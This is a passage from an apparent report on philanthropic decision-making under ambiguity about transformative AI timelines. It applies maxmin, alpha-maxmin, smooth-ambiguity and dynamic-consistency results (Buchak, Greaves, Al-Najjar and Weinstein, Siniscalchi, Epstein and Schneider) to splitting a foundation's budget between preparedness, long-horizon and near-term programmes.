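The theorem also doesn't require the same probability in separate decisions. The maxmin funder's even split fits *p* = 0.375. If preparedness became worth 20 in the early case, their new split would fit a probability of about 0.23, even though their beliefs about AI had not changed. One probability would fit both decisions only if the funder treated them as parts of a single plan, and even then it would describe the plan rather than their opinion about AI. The theorem also relies on lotteries between options. Without them, no option beats the even split with overheads in every state, yet no probability fits that split.

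The theorem does give a funder with a credal set a reason to apply E-admissibility to whole plans. In the two-bet case, accepting A only, B only or both is best for some value of *p* between 0.2 and 0.7, and rejecting both is best for none. The funder can still choose among those three plans and avoids the sure loss of 5, without claiming to know *p*.

### Grants made one at a time

Foundations often face choices similar to these bets. For example, staff might reject a long-horizon proposal in March because AI may come early, then reject a preparedness proposal in September because AI may come late. Each decision is defensible, but together they could leave the money idle when funding both proposals would have done good whenever AI arrived.

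Judging the sequence as a whole suits this funder best. If the funder considers both proposals at the same meeting, even maximality forbids rejecting both, since accepting both is better under every distribution. If they arrive months apart, the funder can choose a plan at the start of the year, such as dividing the budget evenly, and judge each proposal by what it adds to that plan. This doesn't require staff to have stable instincts about AI timelines, and Mahtani gives reason to doubt that they do.

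Elga's question about Sally has less force for an institution. He stipulated that she loses nothing by breaking a plan, whereas a foundation has applicants and other funders who rely on its announced budget. Where those costs are small, his objection still stands, and the funder has to think that following through on a good plan is worthwhile in itself. (New evidence can also give a funder a reason to abandon a plan, but Elga's case excludes it.)

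Elga's argument assumes that the person knows about both offers in advance, so a funder who had no idea in March that a preparedness proposal was coming has not made the mistake he describes. But most foundations know roughly what kinds of proposal they will receive in a year, so they can plan for the mix even if they don't know who will apply.

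## Does ambiguity aversion favour AI work, long-horizon investment or near-term aid?

A foundation that judges its grants as one plan still has to decide which option is the cautious one. It could fund AI preparedness in case transformative AI arrives early, protect the long-horizon programme in case it arrives late, or instead fund aid that works whatever the date. The philosopher Lara Buchak studies choices of this kind in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023). She doesn't discuss arrival dates, but her models can easily be applied to them.

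### Two charities

Buchak imagines a donor with $200 to give to charities A and B. Each charity does either 1 or 2 units of good per $100, and the donor does not know which. Let *E* be the event that A does 2 units per $100, and *F* the event that B does. Giving everything to A has an expected value of 2 + 2*p*(*E*), giving everything to B has 2 + 2*p*(*F*), and splitting the money equally has 2 + *p*(*E*) + *p*(*F*). The value of the split is halfway between the other two, so a donor with precise probabilities never strictly prefers it to both.

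Now suppose that each probability could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Either charity alone is worth between 2.5 and 3.5. If both probabilities can be low at once, the split has the same range of values, and the donor gains nothing from it. But if the charities rely on opposing scientific models, so that *p*(*E*) + *p*(*F*) = 1 under every distribution, the split is worth exactly 3.

Buchak values these options by alpha-maxmin, with alpha as the weight on the highest expected utility. This report puts alpha on the lowest, so her alpha of 0.25 is 0.75 here. With that weight, each charity alone is worth 2.75, and an ambiguity-averse donor splits the money.

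Dividing money between preparedness and the long-horizon programme can reduce exposure to ambiguity about the arrival date, because preparedness needs early arrival, the long-horizon programme needs late arrival, and the probabilities of the two add up to 1. Dividing it between two preparedness programmes that both need early arrival would not reduce that exposure.

Buchak says these results depend on a flat status quo, in which the world without the donation has a single known value. If charity A protects against an existing danger, for example, a cautious donor may do best to give it the whole $200.

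### Sure gains and insurance

Buchak also compares three programmes with the same expected value. A steady programme, such as bednets, adds 1 unit of good. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the probability of a disaster worth −100 units by 0.01. An "existential lottery", such as a plan to settle Mars, raises the probability of a triumph worth 100 units by 0.01.

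Someone who dislikes risk gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and therefore ranks insurance first, the steady programme next and the lottery last. Ambiguity aversion gives a different order. If the donation could change the probability by anything from 0.005 to 0.015, the insurance and the lottery each add between 0.5 and 1.5 units. A maxmin donor counts each as 0.5, and so ranks the steady programme first and the other two equal. A donor who dislikes both risk and ambiguity will choose insurance or the steady programme depending on which dislike is stronger.

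If AI preparedness is a kind of insurance, this seems to show that ambiguity aversion favours near-term aid over it. But the model treats the probability of the disaster as known, and only the effect of the donation as ambiguous. Suppose instead that the donation reliably cuts the probability of disaster by a tenth, and that this probability is anything from 0.05 to 0.15. (These figures are stipulated.) The cut is still between 0.005 and 0.015. Leaving out the triumph, the donor now faces these expected values for the world as a whole:

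| | Disaster probability 0.05 | Disaster probability 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No donation | −5 | −15 |
| Steady programme | −4 | −14 |
| Insurance | −4.5 | −13.5 |

Maxmin now favours the insurance, because it achieves most when the danger is greatest. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about human extinction in *On the desire to make a difference*. The size of that risk is already very ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes the total value of the world more ambiguous.

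### Adding the rest of the world

The same thing happens in the two-programme example. If the budget is one unit and a share *x* goes to preparedness, the expected value of the grants is 8 − 8*p* + (16*p* − 6)*x*. This leaves out the value of everything the funder did not pay for. Under this calculation, the maxmin choice is an even split.

Suppose early arrival is dangerous, so that the rest of the world is worth 100 units if arrival is late and nothing if it is early. The expected total becomes

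108 − 108*p* + (16*p* − 6)*x*

The total falls as *p* rises, whatever *x* is, so the worst distribution is always *p* = 0.7. The total is then 32.4 + 5.2*x*, which increases with *x*, so maxmin puts everything into preparedness.

If the 100 units instead come only with early arrival, perhaps because AI is needed to prevent some other catastrophe, the total is 8 + 92*p* + (16*p* − 6)*x*. This rises with *p*, so the worst distribution is *p* = 0.2 whatever the value of *x*. The total there is 26.4 − 2.8*x*, which falls as *x* rises, so everything goes to the long-horizon programme. The table gives the lowest expected total in each case.

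| Share to preparedness | Grants only | 100 more if late | 100 more if early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.4 | 32.4 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 37.6 | 23.6 |

An even split keeps the value of the grants from depending on the arrival date, but the date affects much more than the grants. A funder who counts all of its effects already stands to lose heavily in one of the two cases, so they spend the whole budget on improving that case.

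The background does not have to be large for this to happen. If the rest of the world is worth *D* more when arrival is late, the best share for preparedness is (8 + *D*)/16, as long as *D* is between −8 and 8. Beyond those limits the whole budget goes to one programme. Eight units is what the funder's entire budget would achieve in the long-horizon programme if arrival were late, and the arrival of transformative AI presumably has far larger effects than any foundation's grants. So in practice the even split is best only for a funder who counts their own contribution alone, or who thinks the world would be about equally good whether arrival is early or late.

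Alpha-maxmin also stops recommending a hedge. With the dangerous background, the lowest expected total is always at 0.7 and the highest at 0.2, so the funder acts exactly like someone with the precise probability

*p* = 0.2 + 0.5*α*

They buy only preparedness if *α* is above 0.35 and only the long-horizon programme if it is below. If early arrival is the welcome case, the formula becomes *p* = 0.7 − 0.5*α*. The switching point is *p* = 0.375, so a funder with *α* = 0.75 buys preparedness if early arrival is unwelcome (*p* = 0.575) and the long-horizon programme if it is welcome (*p* = 0.325).

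The smooth rule behaves similarly. With a weight of 0.3 on *p* = 0.7, the rest on *p* = 0.2 and a logarithmic *φ*, it allocates 36% of the budget to preparedness when only the grants count. With the dangerous background, it allocates the whole budget to preparedness, even though an ambiguity-neutral funder using the average probability of 0.35 would buy only the long-horizon programme.

### Is early arrival the bad case?

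Many people who work on AI safety would readily choose the dangerous background, but Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives some reasons to hesitate. The research note compares futures in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It puts the risk of an AI takeover highest in the 2027 case, where progress would probably be fastest and institutions would have the least time to prepare.

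If there is no takeover, however, Forethought estimates that the future is 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because there is less risk of a few people seizing extreme power. It also estimates that the future is 55–90% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments, such as China's, would probably have more influence by 2045. These figures are rough, and Forethought has limited confidence in them.

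Dividing one range by the other, a future without takeover is worth between 68% and 97% as much in the 2045 case as in the 2027 case. Late arrival is then the better background only if it makes avoiding a takeover sufficiently more likely. Compared with 2035, the chance would have to be 55–90% higher. If the chance of avoiding takeover were already 70% in the 2035 case, even certain safety in the 2045 case would raise it by only 43%, and late arrival would be worse overall. Someone who thinks takeover very likely in the early cases would reach the opposite conclusion. (Automated AI research may also come some years before transformative AI, so the 2035 case could count as late in the two-programme example.)

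A funder who can't tell which background is real might put both in the credal set. With probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7, the worst combination is the background where early arrival is needed and a 0.2 chance that it happens, so maxmin puts everything into the long-horizon programme. If the lower end were 0.3, an even split would again be best. It is hard to believe that half a foundation's budget should depend on whether its lowest probability is 0.2 or 0.3, when nobody can estimate either end that accurately.

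### Caring about one's own difference

A funder could defend the even split by saying they care about the difference they make. Greaves and colleagues define this as how much better the outcome is than if the person had done nothing. They argue that benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, and that being cautious about the difference one makes can conflict with that desire.

In one of their examples, Catalina can befriend either or both of two parties before an election, and it is very unclear which will win. Afterwards, she can improve the country in proportion to her friendship with the winner. If she dislikes ambiguity in her own contribution, she should befriend both. If she dislikes ambiguity in how well the country does, she should spend all her time on the party that would govern worse, because her help would be most needed if that party won. A funder who thinks the early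 arrival of transformative AI would be dangerous faces the same choice when deciding how much to spend on preparing for it.

Their main objection is that several people who are cautious in this way can defeat the aim they share. Bussaba and Rochana each choose between an urn with 50 black and 50 red balls and an urn with 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn from each urn and settles all bets on that urn. Bussaba wins if her ball is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. If the probability of black in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, each of them prefers the known urn when her *α* is above about 0.62. Exactly one of them then wins, so together they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have done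 10.5 lives' worth of good for certain.

Specialist foundations could make this mistake on a larger scale. Suppose one foundation can fund either preparedness or a safe programme worth 3.7 whenever transformative AI arrives, and another can fund either the long-horizon programme or the same safe one. Each has one unit to spend and applies maxmin to its own contribution. Either ambiguous programme could be worth less than 3.7, so both foundations choose the safe one, for a total of 7.4. If both had funded their ambiguous programmes, the total would have been 10 whether arrival was early or late.

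Foundations that cared about the total could also end up at 7.4 if each expected the other to choose the safe option. But they could fix that by talking to each other, because once one had promised to fund its ambiguous programme, the other would want to do the same. If each cares only about its own contribution, talking doesn't change the outcome. Greaves and colleagues think this shows that the preferences are at fault, not bad luck or poor communication.

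They admit that the argument is not conclusive, because someone could hold that benevolent people are sometimes open to this kind of defeat. It is their only argument of this strength against difference-making *ambiguity* aversion. Difference-making *risk* aversion can also lead someone to reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. They find no equivalent problem for ambiguity aversion.

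They suggest that people may really want their own lives to be meaningful, but doubt that this helps someone who was supposed to find meaning through benevolence. A foundation might have a different motive, such as needing to show its donors results. That would explain why the foundation hedges, but it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to want it to hedge.

The two foundations would avoid the loss if each counted the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two. Once it includes every other funder, and then everyone else whose actions affect the outcome, the group's contribution is hard to distinguish from the value of the world.

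### Can the difference-making view be repaired?

*Better difference-making views* expresses considerable sympathy for this kind of caution but says the standard version is badly designed. It is mostly about risk aversion, but says some of its objections also apply to ambiguity aversion. One is that the view favours whatever option counts as the default.

Suppose the default is to repeat last year's budget, which went entirely to the long-horizon programme. Moving a share *x* to preparedness changes the expected value by (16*p* − 6)*x*, which is between −2.8*x* and 5.2*x*. Since the move could lower the expected value, a maxmin funder refuses it. But if last year's budget had gone entirely to preparedness, moving the same share to the long-horizon programme would change the expected value by between −5.2*x* and 2.8*x*, so the funder would refuse that too and keep whichever programme they started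 with.

One repair in the essay is to measure the difference in both directions. Applied to ambiguity, this means taking the lowest gain from switching and subtracting the lowest gain from switching back. For a move from the long-horizon programme to preparedness, that is −2.8 − (−5.2) = 2.4, so the funder moves. For the opposite move it is −2.4, so a funder who starts with preparedness stays there, and the starting point no longer matters. However, a funder with the midpoint probability of 0.45 would make the same choices, so the repair also removes the ambiguity aversion.

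Another repair ranks each option's results from worst to best and compares them rank by rank, regardless of the circumstances that produce them. If we do this with expected values, preparedness is ahead of the long-horizon programme by 1.2 at every rank. But sorting ignores hedging, which was also the objection to Frick and colleagues' axiom. The essay concedes that sorting gives up part of what makes difference-making attractive.

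A third possibility is to compare every option with a random choice among those available. If these are the two whole programmes, a random choice is worth 5 at every *p*. Relative to that, preparedness makes a difference of between −1.4 and 2.6 and an even split makes no difference, so a maxmin funder who may divide the money still splits it evenly. This keeps the hedge without favouring last year's budget. However, adding or removing an option changes the default, which can change how the other options compare. The essay's author can accept that where there is a good reason for it, but finds it rather unnatural to imagine choosing in complete ignorance of one's options.

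Defenders of the standard view could reply that a difference always occurs in a particular circumstance, so it does no harm to prefer an option that looks worse only after its outcomes are sorted. This is a fair answer to the objection from stochastic dominance, but it doesn't justify the cautious choices of the two specialist foundations, which produce 7.4 instead of 10 in every circumstance.

### When does near-term aid win?

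Suppose the funder can also buy near-term aid, such as pain relief, that is worth *c* per unit regardless of when transformative AI arrives. A funder who follows maxmin and counts only their own contribution puts everything into aid once *c* is above 5, because the other two programmes together can guarantee only 5. A funder with a precise probability of 0.45 values preparedness at 5.6, so they choose aid only if *c* is above 5.6. If *c* is 5.3, ambiguity aversion therefore moves the budget from AI work to aid, as Buchak's comparison would suggest.

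A maxmin funder who counts the value of the whole world is harder to persuade. If early arrival is dangerous, they evaluate every option using a 0.7 probability of early arrival, at which preparedness is worth 7.6. If early arrival is good, they use a probability of 0.2, at which the long-horizon programme is worth 6.4.

| Funder | Aid wins if it is worth more than |
| --- | --- |
| Maxmin, own contribution only | 5 |
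| Precise probability of 0.45 | 5.6 |
| Maxmin, whole world, early arrival welcome | 6.4 |
| Maxmin, whole world, early arrival dangerous | 7.6 |

Ambiguity aversion therefore favours near-term aid only on the difference-making reading. Even then, *c* is constant only if the funder leaves out aid's effects on the further future, which Greaves and colleagues also consider very ambiguous.

Donors tend to prefer charities with reliable results, but perhaps not because they dislike ambiguity. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, recruited 1,506 people in the UK and analysed the choices of 1,245. Each could give up to 75 pence of their earnings to one of two real charities. One worked on deworming, cash transfers or bednets, and the other on preventing pandemics, nuclear war or harm from AI. Only 35.8% gave anything, and 84.7% of those donors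 chose the charity with the more reliable results.

Participants also set prices on bets like Ellsberg's. About 34% valued the ambiguous urn less than the known one, 47% valued them equally, and the rest preferred the ambiguous urn. These attitudes did not predict which charity people chose. However, the main analysis covered only 307 donors, and within its margin of error, a ten-pence difference in urn prices could go with a change of up to about 13 percentage points in the choice of charity. Donors who picked the less certain charity did tend to rate it as more impactful, and many of the others may have thought that bednets do more good. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes also acknowledge that laboratory measures of ambiguity aversion may not apply to charitable giving.

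### Reasons to diversify with a precise probability

Dislike of ordinary risk is one good reason a funder can have for supporting several causes without having imprecise beliefs. Suppose the probability of early arrival is exactly 0.45, and the funder discounts the better outcome by squaring its probability, which matches the figures in one of Buchak's illustrations. Preparedness is then worth 2 + 0.45² × 8 = 3.62 and the long-horizon programme 0.55² × 8 = 2.42, while an even split is worth 5 for certain. This funder splits the budget evenly, just as a maxmin funder does, so an observer can't tell from the split alone whether a funder is averse to risk or to ambiguity. The background matters here too, because with 100 extra units in the late case, the same funder puts everything into preparedness.

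Diminishing returns are a more ordinary reason. Suppose each programme's results grow with the square root of the money it receives, so that four times the money does twice as much good. At a precise *p*, the best share for preparedness is

*x* = (2 + 8*p*)² / ((2 + 8*p*)² + (8 − 8*p*)²)

| Probability of early arrival | Share with linear returns | Share with square-root returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
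| 0.2 | 0% | 24% |
| 0.36 | 0% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 91% |

The budget no longer jumps at 0.375. A funder who acts on a probability of 0.4 when 0.36 is right loses about 0.2% of the achievable value, compared with about 5% under linear returns. An arbitrary choice of probability near the switching point therefore matters much less, although the difference between 0.2 and 0.7 still matters a lot.

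Returns usually diminish with everyone's total spending on a cause, so a small funder has to consider what others are spending. Suppose other funders have already put 60 units into preparedness and 40 into the long-horizon programme, again with square-root returns. The next unit does more good in preparedness only if *p* is above about 0.44. A funder with a probability of 0.4 should therefore give it to the long-horizon programme, although they would have chosen preparedness if returns were linear. The field as a whole ends up diversified, even though each small funder may support only one cause. Ord also recommends a balanced portfolio, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview, though he grants that work aimed at short timelines has some advantages.

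A foundation could also give later arrival dates more weight in its grants than a researcher gives them in choosing a project, even if they agree on every probability. Forethought argues that it would be difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully if AI research were automated by 2027, because new projects and researchers need time to get going. Among timelines of two to ten years, it expects people who can already work on reducing takeover risk to have the most leverage on the shorter ones, and funders on the longer ones.

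Finally, some preparedness work may keep its value if transformative AI arrives late. One reply to Ord's essay argues for concentrating on short timelines because work aimed at them should transfer fairly well to longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is easier than the reverse, because slow AI progress would leave time to switch. He makes an exception for projects such as community building, which take years and can't be hurried at the end.

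The two-programme example gives preparedness a value of only 2 if arrival is late. Raising this to 5 lowers the switching point from 0.375 to 0.23. If the late value is above 5.5, the switching point falls below 0.2 and preparedness is better under every distribution the funder holds, so ambiguity about the date does not affect the choice. However, another commenter objected that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. If preparedness money encouraged that and did 2 units of harm when arrival was late, the switching point would rise to 0.5.

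## Will the funder abandon its own plan as the years pass?

A funder who hedges between arrival dates must carry out the hedge over many years, during which some of those dates will pass. They can prepare by deciding now what they will do in each case. A funder is dynamically consistent if, when nothing unforeseen happens, they carry out the plan they judged best at the start. Someone who maximises expected utility with a precise distribution, and conditions it on whatever they learn, is always dynamically consistent, but a funder who follows maxmin may not be.

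The funder also needs a way to revise the credal set. The standard one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is prior-by-prior updating, which conditions every member of the set *P* on the new evidence *E*:

P(*X* | *E*) = { *p*(*X* and *E*) / *p*(*E*) : *p* in *P*, *p*(*E*) > 0 }

### The three-period example

Consider an invented example in which transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, from 2031 to 2040, or after 2040 or never. The funder gives the middle period a probability of exactly 0.3. They give the first period a probability *e*, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, and the last period the remaining 0.7 − *e*. They already hold a project worth 10 if AI arrives by the end of 2030. If AI has not arrived by the start of 2031, they must then put a sum of money into either a ten-year programme or an endowment for work after 2040.

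| Plan | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early project, then programme | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Early project, then endowment | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Planning on the programme has an expected value of 10*e* + 3, which is between 4 and 9. Planning on the endowment has an expected value of 10*e* + 10(0.7 − *e*), which is 7 under every distribution. A maxmin funder therefore plans on the endowment.

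If AI has not arrived by 2031, prior-by-prior updating divides the other two probabilities by 1 − *e*. The middle period then has a probability between 0.33 and 0.75, and the last period between 0.25 and 0.67.

| Choice | Lowest value when planning | Lowest value in 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme | 4 | 3.33 |
| Endowment | 7 | 2.5 |

The maxmin funder now prefers the programme and drops the plan.

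The news does not change which option is better under any single distribution in the set. The endowment is better wherever *e* is below 0.4, and the programme is better wherever it is above. But the funder now fears a different distribution. In advance, a high *e* was bad for the endowment but equally good for the early project, so the two effects offset each other. By 2031 the early project is over, and a high *e* only means that little probability is left for the years after 2040. The distribution with *e* = 0.6 gave a fairly high probability to something that did not happen, but under prior-by-prior updating it still counts as much as the others.

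The reversal still happens if the middle probability could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35. The lowest planned values would then be 3.5 for the programme and 6.5 for the endowment, and in 2031 they would be 2.78 and 1.25. The early project is worth 10 in the example, but any value above 4 produces the reversal. It does not happen if early arrival is a disaster on balance. A funder who counts the value of the whole world and fears early arrival would plan on the programme from the start and keep to it.

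### Reversals and changes of mind

Dropping a plan is often sensible. Suppose a funder has the precise probability *e* = 0.35, so that the last period gets 0.35 and the middle period 0.3. They plan on the endowment. In 2031 they learn of a research result that was twice as likely to appear if AI was going to arrive in the 2030s than if it was going to arrive later. The odds of the middle period against the last are now 0.6 to 0.35, and the funder switches to the programme. The switch is consistent with their original views, because they would have been happy to write "the endowment, unless this result appears" into the plan at the start.

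The maxmin funder had no such result and learned only that AI had not arrived by 2030, which is the one situation the plan was for. If they had known in advance that they would learn only this, they would still have asked for the endowment.

The two cases will be hard to tell apart, because by 2031 a funder will have seen several more years of AI research and can always cite some of it to justify a switch. A written plan helps a little if it states which findings would justify one. But it can't cover findings that nobody thought of, and a funder who responds to those isn't breaking the plan.

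### The case against ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (published in a journal in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*), think that problems of this kind discredit the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn and every rule designed to permit them. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analysed. Many people pass this test when they make a single bet on the urn, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the same people ought to be embarrassed when they see what their preferences imply over time.

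The funder can therefore end up worse off in every outcome than if they had chosen differently. Suppose they can commit the money to the programme now for free, or pay 0.1 to keep the choice open until 2031. They intend to choose the endowment, so they pay the fee, expecting 6.9 instead of at least 4. But in 2031 they choose the programme. Whenever AI arrives, they have 0.1 less than if they had committed to the programme at the start.

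A funder who forces themselves to follow the plan avoids this, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that they will then be influenced by sunk costs. Their example uses an urn, but the same problem arises for the funder. Suppose the funder does not yet own the early project and can buy it for *S*. If they buy it, their best plan is the endowment, worth 7 − *S*. Otherwise it is the programme, worth exactly 3, so they buy the project if it costs less than 4. A funder who was offered it at 3.9 will therefore choose the endowment in 2031, and one who was offered it at 4.1 will choose the programme. By then the project is finished and the money is spent or saved for good, so the two funders choose differently because of a past price, even though they have the same evidence and the same two options.

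The funder could also foresee the reversal and pay to make the final choice before 2031. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this aversion to information, and think a statistician should be ashamed of preferring not to look at the data.

They conclude that credal sets should not be called beliefs, because beliefs should change only in response to facts and should not contradict the plans a person based on them. A single probability distribution meets both requirements, but they argue that no credal set used with an ambiguity-averse rule can do so in general.

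### Siniscalchi's reply

Siniscalchi's 2009 reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts most of the examples but denies that they are embarrassing. It starts from a result that specialists already knew. Under expected utility, dynamic consistency holds alongside consequentialism, which says that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and not on outcomes that are now impossible or on what the person did earlier. Together, these two properties are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle plus ordinary conditioning. Ellsberg's popular choices violate the sure-thing principle, so anyone who makes them has to give up some dynamic consistency or some consequentialism.

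A theorist can therefore have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, but not all three. Siniscalchi thinks every pair is coherent, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein are only stating which pair they prefer. He agrees with them that paying the 0.1 fee without foreseeing the reversal is irrational, because choosing something worse in every outcome is irrational on any view, but a person can foresee the reversal.

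He also denies that the funder contradicts themselves. At the start they prefer being committed to the endowment in 2031, and in 2031 they prefer the programme itself. These preferences are about different things, like those of a smoker who throws away their cigarettes in the morning because they know what they will want in the evening. When the funder pays to decide early, they are buying commitment, which is no evidence either way about whether they dislike information.

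Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with smoking. They say that nobody can reason away an addiction, because it is a fact about the body, whereas people make up their way of modelling uncertainty and can change it. Siniscalchi answers that a person who disliked their model would already have dropped it. If they still have both preferences after thinking it over, their inconsistency alone is not grounds for objecting to how they cope with it.

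This is a good defence of someone whose preferences are settled, but a weaker one for a foundation that is still deciding which rule to adopt. Such a foundation has no settled preferences to respect, so it should count a tendency to drop its plans as a drawback. But it should weigh that against the drawback of becoming precise, which in this example means deciding whether *e* is above or below 0.4. The funder adopted a set because they had no grounds for deciding that.

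### Do alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule escape?

Under alpha-maxmin, with *α* as the weight on the lowest expected value, the plan for the programme is worth 9 − 5*α* and the endowment plan is worth 7, so the funder plans on the endowment if *α* is above 0.4. In 2031 the programme is worth 7.5 − 4.17*α* and the endowment 6.67 − 4.17*α*, so the programme is ahead by 0.83 at every *α*. Every funder with *α* above 0.4 therefore switches to the programme, including one with *α* = 0.5, who weights the highest and lowest expected values equally and might have seemed close to having a precise probability.

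The smooth rule does better in this example, but a funder who uses it can still abandon their plan. Suppose the funder has a logarithmic *φ* and puts a second-order probability *w* on *e* = 0.6 and the rest on *e* = 0.1. Unlike a maxmin funder, they can lower *w* if transformative AI has not arrived by 2030. That outcome had a probability of 0.4 under *e* = 0.6 and 0.9 under *e* = 0.1, so a *w* of 0.5 falls to 0.31. With an initial *w* of 0.5, they plan on the endowment and keep to that plan.

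| *w* before 2031 | Plan: programme | Plan: endowment | 2031: programme | 2031: endowment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.65 | 6.8 | 7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

(The table gives the certain value that the funder would consider equally good.) They reverse when *w* = 0.65, as they do for any *w* between about 0.59 and 0.69. Under the smooth rule, the problem affects only funders who were already close to indifferent.

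Maximality never forces a reversal. If one plan is better than another under every distribution, it remains better under every distribution after conditioning. Zierhut's *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (2019) reports a similar result for markets, where traders with incomplete preferences are always dynamically consistent if they update every prior. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also exempt such preferences from their criticism. But maximality permits both options at both dates here, so the funder may pay 0.1 to keep the choice open and then choose the programme anyway. The funder has to judge whole plans to rule that out, as with Elga's two bets.

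### Enlarging the set

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep both maxmin and prior-by-prior updating, but apply them only to rectangular sets of priors. Write *n* for the probability that AI does not arrive by 2030, and *c* for the probability that it arrives from 2031 to 2040 if it hasn't arrived by then. A set is rectangular if every *n* in it can be paired with every *c* in it. The funder's set isn't rectangular. In it, *n* runs from 0.4 to 0.9 and *c* from 1/3 to 3/4, but *n* times *c* must equal 0.3, so each *n* can be paired with only one *c*.

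Epstein and Schneider prove that a person who follows maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when their set of priors is rectangular and they update it prior by prior. Any set that isn't rectangular has a smallest rectangular set containing it. To expand their set to this one, the funder must add new combinations of *n* and *c*, including the two in the lower half of this table, and everything between them.

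| *n* | *c* | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 3/4 | 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.267 |

With the larger set, the lowest value of planning on the programme is still 4, but the lowest value of planning on the endowment falls to 3.25. So the funder plans on the programme from the start, and nothing they learn about *n* in 2031 changes that. In this example, the larger set also removes the reversal for alpha-maxmin at every *α*. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko find in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2022) that the smooth rule can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism only under a condition similar to rectangularity.

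The drawback is that the funder no longer acts on something they knew. They were sure that the middle period had a probability of 0.3, but now act as if it could be anything from 0.13 to 0.675. The endowment loses its guarantee of 7 because of a distribution that the funder had ruled out. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the enlargement as adding new experts until the set becomes rectangular. If the first two rows of the table are the forecasts of two real experts, the last two are the forecasts of imaginary experts, each combining one real expert's view of the period to 2030 with the other's view of the years after it.

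Epstein and Schneider reply that the set a person uses for decisions need not be the set of probabilities they think possible. It can also reflect how they reason, for example by working backwards from later choices. So the funder can still believe that the middle probability is 0.3. But this weakens the case for caution, which was that the funder can't rule out the distribution they are guarding against. Epstein and Schneider also discuss Ellsberg's urn, where the method turns a known probability of 1/3 into a range and reverses the popular choice. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

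The method is much more natural for a funder whose beliefs were already rectangular. Such a funder might think about one period at a time. They might put the chance of arrival by 2030 between 0.1 and 0.6, and the chance in the following decade, if it hasn't happened by then, between 1/3 and 3/4, with no connection between the two ranges. This funder never knew that the middle probability was 0.3, so they lose nothing by using the method. But timeline models rarely work this way. In a model like that of *AI 2027*, one growth curve determines the chances for every year, so if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, that is evidence about which curve is right and therefore about the 2030s.

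Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the funder will learn and in what order. The funder had an exact probability that AI would arrive in the middle period, so the original set would have been rectangular if they had first learned whether it would arrive then. But they learn about the earliest period first. The problem came from combining an exact probability for a later period with ignorance about an earlier one. An exact probability for the earliest period would have been harmless. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever information a person has, even when it arrives in an inconvenient order.

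### Fitting the beliefs to the plan

Another way to remove the reversal is to leave the original set unchanged and condition only some of its distributions. Maximum likelihood updating, an older proposal, conditions only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what happened. In the example it keeps only *e* = 0.1, under which the endowment is worth 6.67 in 2031 and the programme 3.33, so the funder sticks to its plan. But the rule causes a new reversal if the early project is unavailable. The funder then plans to choose the programme, because it is worth exactly 3 and the endowment could be worth as little as 1. In 2031 the rule again keeps only *e* = 0.1, and the funder switches to the endowment.

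Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that every familiar updating rule for maxmin has this problem, and that the solution is to choose which distributions to keep based on the plan. In the most inclusive version of their solution, the funder first finds the distributions under which the planned choice is best. It then finds the lowest value that choice has under any of them in the new situation, and keeps every distribution that gives the choice at least that value.

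Under the rule, the funder with the early project keeps only the distributions with *e* of at most 0.4, for which the endowment is best. The probability of arrival from 2031 to 2040 is then between 0.33 and 0.5, so the endowment is worth at least 5 and the programme at least 3.33. A funder without the early project, who planned on the programme, keeps the distributions with *e* of at least 0.4 and gives arrival from 2031 to 2040 a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. Both funders carry out their plans.

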